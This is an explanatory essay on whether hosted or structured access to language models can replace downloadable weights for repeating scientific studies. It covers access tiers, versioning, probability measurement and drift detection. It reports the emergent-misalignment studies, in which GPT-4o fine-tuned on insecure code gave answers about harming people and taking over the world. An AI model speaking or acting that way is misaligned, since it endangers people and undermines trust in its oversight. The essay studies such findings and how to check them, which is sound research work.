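# Can structured and remote researcher access replace downloadable model weights?

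## What repeating a study requires, and the kinds of access on offer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its design and its weights, which are billions of learned numbers, determine what it computes. Some developers release open-weight models by publishing the weights, the code that runs them and the tokenizer that cuts text into units. Anyone can download these if the licence permits. Other developers share the weights only with chosen partners, and outsiders reach these closed models over the internet. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* uses the term structured access for a controlled form of this, in which people can use and study a model under rules that the developer sets and enforces, but can't take a copy. Any model that runs on someone else's computers, whether open-weight or closed, is a hosted model to its user. Scientists who study these systems need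 colleagues to be able to check their results, and how far hosted models allow this is disputed.

### A finding and its check

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after further training on insecure code, GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including talk of harming people and taking over the world. They named the effect emergent misalignment. Their best-known figure, a 20% rate of misaligned answers, came from eight questions they had picked after the fact because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

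A second team, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), checked the finding in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They went back to the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06, trained it on insecure code through OpenAI's service and compared it with a version trained on secure code. They wrote 240 new prompts to replace the eight questions. The effect appeared again on all six of their benchmarks and was strongest on deception, where misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points.

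They also tried the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, but only two, both very large, showed the effect in both training runs. Because they controlled the training of these models, they could save a copy every five steps and see when the wider misbehaviour began. It usually began late, after the models had acquired an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill. They could not check this for GPT-4o because OpenAI's service provided no intermediate copies. Instead, they slowed the training down, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding skill. That result fits their explanation but doesn't show when the change occurs inside GPT-4o.

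### What there is to observe

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens x_1, …, x_t, a model with weights θ computes an output distribution p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t), which gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary will come next. Software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Two runs of the same model can therefore produce different text from identical distributions, and a researcher who sees only the text has a noisy sample of those distributions.

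The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a list of intermediate values for each token, called activations. It computes new activations for each input using the same weights. Gradients measure how much a chosen output would change if an activation, an input or a weight changed slightly, so they help researchers locate the parts of the computation that matter for an answer.

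Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small example of work on activations in *NNsight and NDIF*. They prompted the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B with "The truth is the" and set three values in one of its middle layers to 10. This inverted the meaning of the continuation, with "lie" appearing in place of "truth".

Fine-tuning, the method used in the Betley experiment, means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training.

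### Reproduction and replication

Repeating a study can mean reproducing it or replicating it. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results from a new study of the same question with its own data. For language models, reproducing a study means rerunning the same analysis on the same model, while replicating it means testing the same claim with a new experiment.

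One can often expect a reproduction to match the original results almost to the last digit, but the National Academies ask only that a replication's results agree within the uncertainty of the system under study. Schreiber and Goldstein use both words for their work on GPT-4o, but by these definitions it was a replication, since they trained their own copies and wrote their own prompts. They also tested whether the finding generalises to 12 other models, and mostly it did not.

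The distinction between reproduction and replication matters more when someone else hosts the model. If a reproduction fails and the model is certainly the same, the fault lies in the original analysis or the rerun, and the two teams can go through their code until they find it. If the host may have altered the model in the meantime, neither team can rule out that change as the cause. Replication tolerates small changes in the model better, though such changes make a failed replication harder to interpret.

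### Four requirements and how to test them

Repeating a study in five years requires that a second team can still run the identical model. That is already ruled out for the GPT-4o finding, because OpenAI will shut down gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and every fine-tuned version of it on 14 January 2027, less than two and a half years after opening the model to fine-tuning. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. It says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown through its sales team. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026) used three models, one of which, GPT-4.1, will also shut down on 14 January, about seven months after the study.

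A developer can preserve a model without keeping it available. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released. This allows the company to bring those models back but does not oblige it to. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic kept that model available to paying chat users after retiring it in January 2026, and to programmers on request. The company made no such commitment for its other models.

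In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) say a closed provider would have to offer a choice of exact version, lasting access to old versions, and some assurance that both promises hold. They know of no provider that offers all this. A downloaded model stays fixed if the team keeps its own dated copy, which it needs because a public repository can also change or vanish. Even then, different chips, software versions or numerical precision can change the model's behaviour, so a team repeating the study needs a record of those as well.

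*Independence* is whether the second team can do the work if the provider objects or closes. Shevlane sees the power to withdraw access as a main attraction of structured access. A developer that sees its model doing harm can narrow its use or cut off people who break the rules, which is impossible once copies are in circulation. Researchers can lose access in the same way, even when the provider is only winding down a product, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped taking fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop taking new jobs from its remaining customers. A university group that had never run a fine-tuning job with OpenAI therefore could not have repeated the Betley paper's central experiment on GPT-4o in the summer of 2026.

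Anthropic has promised to preserve weights for at least the lifetime of the company, so the promise does not cover the "or closes" half of the test. A host other than the developer helps somewhat. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Argonne National Laboratory in the United States now runs a service that offers researchers models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Research that uses the service depends on the laboratory's budget and priorities rather than on a developer's product plans. That dependence is mild for an open-weight model, because another host can run the model instead.

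*Can anyone delay or cut the results?* A team working on downloaded weights is bound only by the licence. The question matters more when a company gives outsiders deep access to a closed system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should get more access than they do now, and suggests non-disclosure agreements, among other safeguards, to contain the security risk. Depending on its wording, such an agreement may cover only trade secrets or the findings themselves. The paper also argues that outside access stops developers from reporting only their best test runs, but it can do so only if the outsiders are free to report the bad ones.

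A second team may need access to the model's *internals*, both to read them and to change them. An activation may correlate with an answer without contributing to it, and the direct way to check is to change the activation and see whether the answer changes. Evaluators distinguish levels of access. As Charnock and colleagues define them, black-box access means sending queries and seeing outputs; grey-box access adds a limited view of internals, such as some activations or token probabilities; and white-box access adds full activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider exposes its internal states to users.

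Not every study needs all of these. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed a fact about GPT-4o's behaviour without seeing its internals, but their account of when the behaviour emerges depends on models they could train themselves.

### The forms of access

Researchers meet seven arrangements in practice, listed here roughly from the shallowest to the deepest.

1. A chat product, such as ChatGPT in a browser. The user types text and gets text back, from a system that may wrap hidden instructions, filters and web search around the model.
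2. A public API (application programming interface), through which a researcher's own code sends requests in bulk. It often lets the user name a dated version and adjust how the software picks tokens, and a few APIs return probabilities for some of the tokens.
3. Free or subsidised academic access. The interface is usually the one that paying customers use, and the scheme changes who pays and who qualifies.
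4. Hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider trains and hosts the altered model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) opened this to all paying developers at $25 per million training tokens.
5. A remote-internals service, which runs the researcher's code inside a hosted model and sends back activations, gradients or measurements. The main example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project with funding from the US National Science Foundation.
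6. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works with a developer's internal systems under an agreement. What the assessor can see depends on that agreement and may go well beyond the model, to training data or the company's own test results.
7. Downloadable weights. The researcher holds the model and can run, inspect, alter and store it, given enough hardware.

The list is ordered for convenience. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that describing access as a single spectrum suggests that each step up brings a proportionate gain in what people can do. They prefer to ask which part of a model is on offer, what one may do with it, and who may do it. The list supports their view. Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer change the weights without seeing any activations. An embedded evaluator may know far more about a company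 than any NDIF user but have fewer ways to experiment on the model, or less freedom to write about it.

### Two meanings of "replace"

People who ask whether remote access can replace downloadable weights may have either of two questions in mind.

For models that are already public, the question is whether a remote service can replace having one's own copy. The case for remote access is mostly practical. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory, or at least 13 high-end 80-gigabyte chips, before any experiment begins. Many researchers settle for weaker models. In the same group's survey, 60.6% of the interpretability papers that appeared after February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, although much stronger open-weight models existed by then. NDIF's *Unlock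 the mysteries inside large-scale AI* describes a service that gives researchers access to the internals of open models as large as Llama-3.1-405B without a copy of their own. If the service fails or closes, the weights are still public, and a determined team can rent machines to continue its work.

The other question is whether remote access can replace releasing the weights of closed models. Shevlane proposed this kind of access by analogy with research on confidential health records, where scientists submit code and receive only results. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes serving large open models as NDIF's first task, and hosting closed ones, with technical barriers against theft of the weights, as part of its longer-term vision. The public has no copy of a closed model to fall back on, so stability and independence depend on whoever holds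 the weights. Success with open models does not show that a closed developer would grant the same access or maintain it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best downloadable models only several months behind the proprietary frontier, which is close enough for questions about language models in general. But downloadable models are a poor substitute for closed ones when the question is about a particular, widely used product. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, ten of the 12 downloadable models failed to show emergent misalignment consistently. A second team limited to downloadable models would probably have picked one of those ten, and would not have learned whether the original report on GPT-4o was right.

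## Which scientific claims each level of access can support

OpenAI's fine-tuning service let Schreiber and Goldstein confirm that GPT-4o misbehaved, but it was too limited to show when during training the change occurred. Researchers have tried to work out more generally which claims need which level of access. They first treated this as a design problem for developers who wanted outsiders to study their models, and later as a methodological problem for the scientists already studying them.

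### The proposal for access at arm's length

Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access* that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who publishes the weights gives people both, so they can alter the model as well as use it. If the developer runs the model in the cloud instead, users get the tool without the information they would need to rebuild it. The developer can then set "use controls", which govern who may use the model and for what, and back them with "modification and reproduction controls", which stop users from getting around these rules by retraining or copying the model. His main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI model that approved users reached through an API.

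Shevlane hoped that research could recover much of what it loses when the weights stay private. A developer could vet a proposed modification and let the researcher make it remotely. Researchers could study interpretability, or how a model's internal computation produces its answers, through the code-for-results arrangement that he likened to research on health records. Trusted researchers might see more if they promised not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. In a shorter account of the proposal, Shevlane added checkpoints from earlier in training and special logins for researchers. He thought GPT-3 was already becoming "a very researchable artefact" because users could by then fine-tune it.

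One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane had two replies. The first was that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and could even require developers to admit outside interpretability researchers. He also imagined a "GitHub for structured access", a central host that would hold many developers' models and decide by common standards who may do what. His second reply was that open release leaves each user free to use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. That is a fair point about governing misuse, but a scientist who wants to rerun an experiment needs the freedom to use the model, and under structured access only outside rules that bind the developer would protect that freedom.

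### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find the least access that would still let outsiders do useful safety research. They divided access into four main types:

- Sampling means sending inputs and receiving outputs, possibly with probabilities and a choice of how the software picks tokens.
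- Fine-tuning can use the researcher's own examples, a custom training objective, or rewards for good outputs.
- Inspecting means looking at weights, activations or gradients.
- Modifying means changing the internals while the model runs.

A further category, "meta", covers what surrounds the model, such as its training data, checkpoints and families of related models. Researchers can modify a model without being able to inspect it, for example by setting part of it to zero and watching the effect on the output while the original values stay hidden. They can also train a small classifier on a model's activations without seeing them. A remote service could therefore permit some experiments on internals without revealing the raw numbers.

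Bucknall and Trager drew on published papers and interviews. They collected safety papers that five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) had published since 2020, then added papers that cited those, for a total of 66. In 32 of them, the researchers or their employer had built the model under study. Another 22 used open models, six used an API and six combined these kinds of access. None of the 25 interpretability papers or 19 alignment papers relied on an API alone, but five of the 15 evaluation papers did. Bucknall and Trager define alignment as work on making models more honest, more helpful and less toxic. These counts show what researchers did with the access they had, and the sample leans towards those with extensive access because it started from company publications.

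The 12 interviews partly show what the others had given up. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access had determined which projects they pursued. Seven of the 12 mentioned abilities that appeared only in the largest models. One described telling a model that X stands for sunflowers and then carrying on a conversation about X. GPT-4 did this easily, but the best downloadable models of the time struggled, so the researcher doubted that the mechanisms of those downloadable models were worth studying.

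Eight interviewees complained about missing information. One described a common complaint that a model can change partway through a joint analysis without anyone being told. Another guessed that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only a small part of the model, and designed a comparison with a second model based on that guess. Bucknall and Trager also describe a published case in which an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human ratings, then learned that the model had never been trained that way.

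The interviewees disagreed about whether research on model internals could ever be done through an API. One thought that certain analyses could map where a computation happens without revealing the numbers. Another expected even those analyses to reveal the number and type of layers in a model. A third said that some experiments involve calculations equivalent to seeing the weights. Only two of the 12 interviewees worked on interpretability, so the interviews provide the least evidence about the field that needs the most access. Still, Kembery and colleagues count the interview study among the few empirical studies of what different kinds of access make possible.

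Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs". Researchers could use these to find out which model they were using and how its developer had trained it, get output probabilities, choose among sampling methods, fine-tune models by a documented procedure, and study families of related models. Old versions would stay available after new ones came out. Bucknall and Trager left out access for inspecting and modifying internals because they considered it too sensitive while the methods were so immature. They also proposed giving the most sensitive information only to highly trusted researchers who agreed not to pass it on, and acknowledged that this could limit what those researchers publish. This restriction would also limit replication, because a second team could check a result that depends on undisclosed information only if the same developer trusted them too.

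Closed APIs have since come to reveal less about token probabilities. According to Bucknall and Trager's catalogue, in August 2023 OpenAI's API could return log-probabilities (the logarithms of probabilities) for up to five of the most likely next tokens, while Anthropic's and Google's returned none. OpenAI then stopped letting users get the log-probability of an arbitrary token from one of its GPT-3.5 models. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues wrote that they knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 whose provider reports the probability of a word the user chooses.

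Letting researchers submit code and get back results has been more successful, but with other models. NDIF and its European counterpart, eDIF, do this with open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no outside evaluators had yet piloted white-box access to closed models.

### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues ask what scientific conclusions a given kind of access can justify. Their question applies to any claim about more than a single run, including the modest assumption that a model will behave next month roughly as it does today.

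Past outputs are evidence about a model only if its name still refers to the same system. The versioning problem is that the name may come to refer to a different one. The name GPT-4o covered three dated versions, and the default could move from one to another. A new version may differ greatly from the old one, and researchers have measured large shifts between releases a few months apart. Some products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations. Closed providers rarely disclose the hardware and numerical precision that a rerun would have to match.

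The credit assignment problem arises because a product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search, a calculator, or a second model. If the product does well at arithmetic, the calculator may be the reason. The rule for picking the next token also affects the text, and providers do not generally state which rule they use. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for an outsider to separate these effects. A researcher can study the product as a whole instead, but that shows only how well it performs, not why.

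Their third problem, information restriction, is that text is a poor record of what a model computed. Someone using a model for medical diagnosis would need to know the probability it assigned to its first answer and how close the second came. A user can ask the model to state these figures, but nothing guarantees that they match the probabilities it computed. Generated text is also hard to score, because a correct answer can take many forms. Every automatic scoring method, including grading by another model, makes systematic errors.

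### Leaves or water

Michaelov and colleagues illustrate the information restriction problem with a camper called Marissa, who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. Leaves would be an unusual filling but would work, while water would not. A researcher wants to know whether a model's predictions reflect that difference, although neither word is likely to be the top prediction.

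Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A gives "clothes" a probability of 0.40 as the next word, "leaves" 0.004 and "water" 0.0001. Model B also gives "clothes" 0.40, but it has "leaves" at 0.0001 and "water" at 0.004. If the software always picks the likeliest word, and that word is "clothes", both models write "clothes" every time and their text is identical. The probabilities of the two chosen words tell them apart at once:

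- Model A: p(leaves) / p(water) = 0.004 / 0.0001 = 40
- Model B: p(leaves) / p(water) = 0.0001 / 0.004 = 1/40

Researchers often express such probabilities as surprisal, −log₂ p, which is higher for less expected words. For model A, "leaves" has a surprisal of 8.0 bits and "water" has 13.3. For model B, the two values are swapped.

Text output alone can sometimes support a rough version of this comparison, so Michaelov and colleagues go slightly too far in calling it impossible. If the service draws words at random from the model's unaltered distribution, a researcher can repeat the prompt and count the results. In 1,000 runs, model A would write "leaves" about four times and "water" probably never, which is weak evidence that "leaves" is more probable. Precise estimates take far more runs. With n runs, the relative error in estimating a small probability p is about 1/√(np), so estimating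 the probability of "water" to within 10% would take about a million runs for one sentence. The method also fails if the service discards unlikely words before drawing, as common sampling methods do, and a chat product may not continue the sentence at all.

*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports a real experiment of this kind, which used access that is no longer available. The experiment took 18 scenarios from a psychology study published in 2000. In one, a man who has been wading in a lake dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. The team measured the surprisal of each version, meaning how improbable it was under a given model, using two downloadable models, BERT and RoBERTa, and GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. Only with GPT-3 was surprisal significantly higher for the impossible uses than for the unusual but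 possible ones. The same difference affected how sensible 123 people rated the sentences, and GPT-3's surprisal accounted for about a third of that effect.

One of their measures averaged the surprisal of the object and every word after it, because the purpose becomes clear only later in the sentence. Researchers could hardly estimate this by counting generated text, because the model would rarely produce the whole wording by chance. The probability of that is the product of the probabilities of all the words.

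OpenAI has since retired the original GPT-3 models, so another laboratory can't rerun the measurement that gave the interesting result. It can still rerun the BERT and RoBERTa measurements. Five of the study's six authors later helped write the 2026 paper on closed models.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking a model questions with measuring the probabilities it assigns to words. To test whether a model has learned that "the keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, a researcher can compare the probabilities of a singular and a plural verb in that position, or quote the phrase and ask which word comes next. Across six models and four kinds of task, measuring probabilities generally worked as well as asking questions, or better. The answers also tended to differ more from the measured probabilities when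 the question was less like plain next-word prediction. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the grammar. Michaelov and colleagues add that a question format tends to favour large and heavily fine-tuned models, so it may make closed models look better than they are in a comparison with open ones.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend research that relies on prompts. They propose treating language models as a new kind of organism and prompting as behavioural science, and they point out that prompting first revealed nearly every major ability people attribute to these models. Michaelov and colleagues disagree with them less than it appears, since they allow that a very careful study of text with a strong theory behind it can sometimes support a claim about behaviour. But behavioural science also requires that the animal, or another of its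 species, be available for a second laboratory to study, and defending prompting as a method does not ensure that the same version of a model will remain available.

### Six kinds of claim

Michaelov and colleagues bring the three problems together in a table of six research goals, which runs, lightly reworded, as follows:

| Goal | Closed model that returns only text | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
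| Existence proof (a system did this at least once) | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Generating candidate solutions that people can verify | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, if someone solves versioning | Sufficient |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if someone solves versioning and credit assignment | Sufficient |
| Interpretability from behaviour | Only in principle, if someone solves all three problems | Sufficient |
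| Mechanistic interpretability, from internals | Not sufficient | Sometimes sufficient; may also need training data or code |

The claims in the top two rows are similar but differ in how well readers can check them later. If a closed model finds a mathematical proof, readers can check it without the model. An existence proof about behaviour leaves later readers with only a transcript, so they have to trust whoever recorded it. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in research on how people use deployed products or are harmed by them, because those studies are about the products themselves.

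A single paper can make claims in several rows. Fine-tuned GPT-4o talked of harming people, and this existence proof still holds after the model's shutdown. Betley and colleagues' 6% rate on questions fixed in advance is an evaluation, which others can rerun only on the same version. Schreiber and Goldstein compare GPT-4o with 12 downloadable models, and their comparison also holds only if OpenAI's service added nothing that affected the answers. Their account of when the misbehaviour begins is an interpretability claim.

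Even downloadable weights do not cover everything in the bottom row, because they do not show what data the model was trained on. If the test questions were in that data, a high score may reflect memorization. Studies of how data shapes behaviour may need the data itself, checkpoints, and sometimes several training runs that differ only in their random starting point. A few model families, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, publish data, training code and checkpoints along with the weights.

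Structured access could support some claims that weights alone can't, if a closed developer let researchers query its datasets. Bucknall and Trager suggest letting researchers ask a limited number of times whether a given string occurs in the training data. Charnock and colleagues list controlled dataset queries among the things a developer could offer evaluators.

### When a hosted model returns more than text

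The table's strongest conclusion, that a closed model cannot support mechanistic interpretability, follows from how Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model. They mean a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, such as ChatGPT in a browser. They argue that the extra information providers supply does not generally solve the problems with closed models in practice. Still, the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a service that keeps the weights private but pins the model version and returns activations.

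Their list of remedies suggests what such a service would need. For versioning, the provider would have to guarantee exact and lasting versions, as described earlier. For credit assignment, it could host the language model by itself, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3, or give researchers much fuller control over whatever surrounds the model. For information restriction, it could return either the probabilities of words the researcher chooses or the full output distribution, along with internal states for work on mechanisms.

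The team knew of no closed provider in March 2026 that met these conditions. Some APIs gave probabilities for the text they generated, but their providers did not explain how they calculated the numbers. The team relied on its knowledge of the products and their documentation and did not survey providers systematically. On model internals, its finding agrees with what Charnock and colleagues found two months earlier.

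The paper's advice on hosted open-weight models shows that the location of the computer is not the main obstacle. It recommends such hosts to researchers who lack hardware, and mentions NDIF and eDIF for work on model internals. A host can change the precision or the software without notice, so the paper is too generous when it says that these hosts solve the versioning problem. Under its own closing checklist, an API generally does not count as stable unless the provider guarantees the complete system. The real advantage of an open-weight model is that a researcher who suspects a change can run the public copy elsewhere and compare.

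A closed model on a service of this kind, with a pinned version, full output distributions, activations and gradients, would largely avoid the credit assignment and information restriction problems. Versioning would still require trust, because researchers would have only the provider's word, or some technical proof, that the model had not changed, and they would depend on the provider to keep it running. By the paper's reasoning, the "not sufficient" in the bottom row would then become another "only in principle".

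### Access for evaluations and access for repeating them

Evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, sometimes get access that ordinary API customers do not. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of the three standards the Code allows for: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

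| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries and outputs, the model's written reasoning, checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters switched off on request | Adds fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, filter responses | Adds full activations, gradients and next-token scores, fine-tuning towards a custom objective, full access to filters |
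| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | Adds the developer's evaluation methods and the settings used in deployment | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

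The match with the Code is the authors' interpretation, and they warn that following best practice or the state of the art does not guarantee compliance. They think companies could achieve Level 2 today.

Even Level 1 includes checkpoints, but it would not support the leaves-and-water comparison because it includes no probabilities. Level 2 might not support it either, because it gives log-probabilities only for output tokens, and "leaves" may not be among them. Only Level 3, which gives the model's scores for every possible next token, would be sure to support it.

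The access levels are meant to inform a decision about release. If an evaluator gets a model to do something dangerous, that one demonstration may be enough to settle the decision. In the terms of Michaelov's table, it is an existence proof. A finding of no dangerous behavior is harder to rely on, because the evaluator may have missed something. Charnock and colleagues want deeper access largely to reduce such misses, drawing on work by Stephen Casper and others about the limits of black-box audits.

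To reproduce a result, another team needs access to the same model later. Charnock and colleagues recognise that sustained access to an unchanged model matters for independently replicating evaluation runs, but none of their three access levels requires it. Access may end before a second team has read the report. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access for one week. A model may also change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the released version differs substantially from the one the evaluators tested.

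A month at Level 3 could therefore produce findings about a model's internals that nobody outside the company could ever check. A plain API would be useless for studying internals. But if it kept one version of the model running for ten years and returned the probability of any word a customer asked about, any laboratory that could pay for it could repeat an experiment like the one by Jones and colleagues.

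## Measuring whether a hosted model stays the same

Someone who can't download a model can still query it repeatedly to see whether its answers change. Researchers began doing this with commercial language models in 2023. They first compared scores on test questions, then built statistical tests that detect changes far too small to show in a score.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to the problem. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including maths problems, sensitive questions, code generation and a US medical licensing exam. The best-known task had 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, split evenly between primes and composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On another 500 questions,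 about a different property of whole numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In March, GPT-4's answers to the prime-number questions averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged four characters, usually just "No", and GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite. Answering that way scores about 50% on a set that is half composite.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test showed a change in behaviour but did not show a loss of capability. The version of the paper they read tested only prime numbers. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version did the arithmetic. The March version listed the possible divisors and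 then gave an answer without checking them.

The 84.0% comes from a revision in which Chen and colleagues added the 500 composites. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out those with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which more than half are even and roughly 19 in 20 have a factor below 30. A model that found small factors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on the revised test and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

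This dispute matters little to a team trying to reproduce a result. If the original paper reports 84% and the rerun gives 51%, the reproduction has failed, whether the model lost an ability or stopped following an instruction. A better prompt may bring back the behaviour, but changing the prompt makes it a new experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that drift breaks working methods and that OpenAI's practice of keeping old versions for only a few months made reproducible research hard.

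Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled with different dates, so their result does not show whether a single dated version stays the same over time.

### How many questions a check needs

A fall of 33 points on 1,000 questions is far more than chance could produce. Smaller falls are harder to detect. Suppose a model answered 80% of questions correctly in the original study, and a second team wants to know whether it has dropped to 75%. The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting apparent changes in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop (80% "power"). With n independent questions in each run,

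n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket adds the variances of a single answer in each run. The denominator is the square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions. With 100 questions per run, the team would notice the five-point drop about 13% of the time.

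Using the same questions in both runs helps because the team can look only at the answers that changed. If 12% of all answers change between right and wrong, and accuracy falls by five percentage points overall, about 375 questions are enough to detect the fall. But a team that tests every day at the 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changes.

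These figures help interpret *GardenBench* by Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), which runs about 100 small tests every day on current models from seven companies. In the second half of August 2026, the top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. With so few questions, chance could explain swaps between models with similar scores. A more interesting result came from a trial run in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days. On 29 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had changed the model after release.

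### Drift behind a fixed version name

The best-known evidence of drift within a dated version concerns gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version that Schreiber and Goldstein retrained. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave it the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no upward or downward trend. But daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, with a difference of 0.139 between the cycles' lowest and highest points. Tschisgale and Wulff could not observe the servers, but they speculate that providers may save computing power at busy times, for example by sending some requests to a compressed copy of the model.

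The size of the effect is uncertain too. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an average of ten answers varies by about 0.08 by chance, while each of the six identified rhythms had an amplitude of about 0.015. The measurements also covered only one problem.

Other measurements found less variation over time. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that a linear hour-of-day term explained less than 0.01% of the variance in correctness for every model tested, although a straight line fits a daily cycle poorly. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1's average results were fairly stable over five days.

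In a much larger study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compare token probabilities instead of scoring answers. They send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token back, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log-probability over a set of requests, repeat this later, and take the mean difference between the two sets. They then use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference. They pool all the requests, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for a test that compares generated text.

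They then checked 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) hourly for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three suspected changes in about 11 endpoint-years of observation, while the seven other hosts had 34 in about 32, roughly four times the rate. When the team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

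None of OpenAI's own 19 endpoints changed by this measure. The team's published examples include gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which it followed from June to December 2025, covering the whole physics experiment. Both findings can be true, because the detector compares one day's 24 hourly samples with the next day's, and a daily rhythm would average out.

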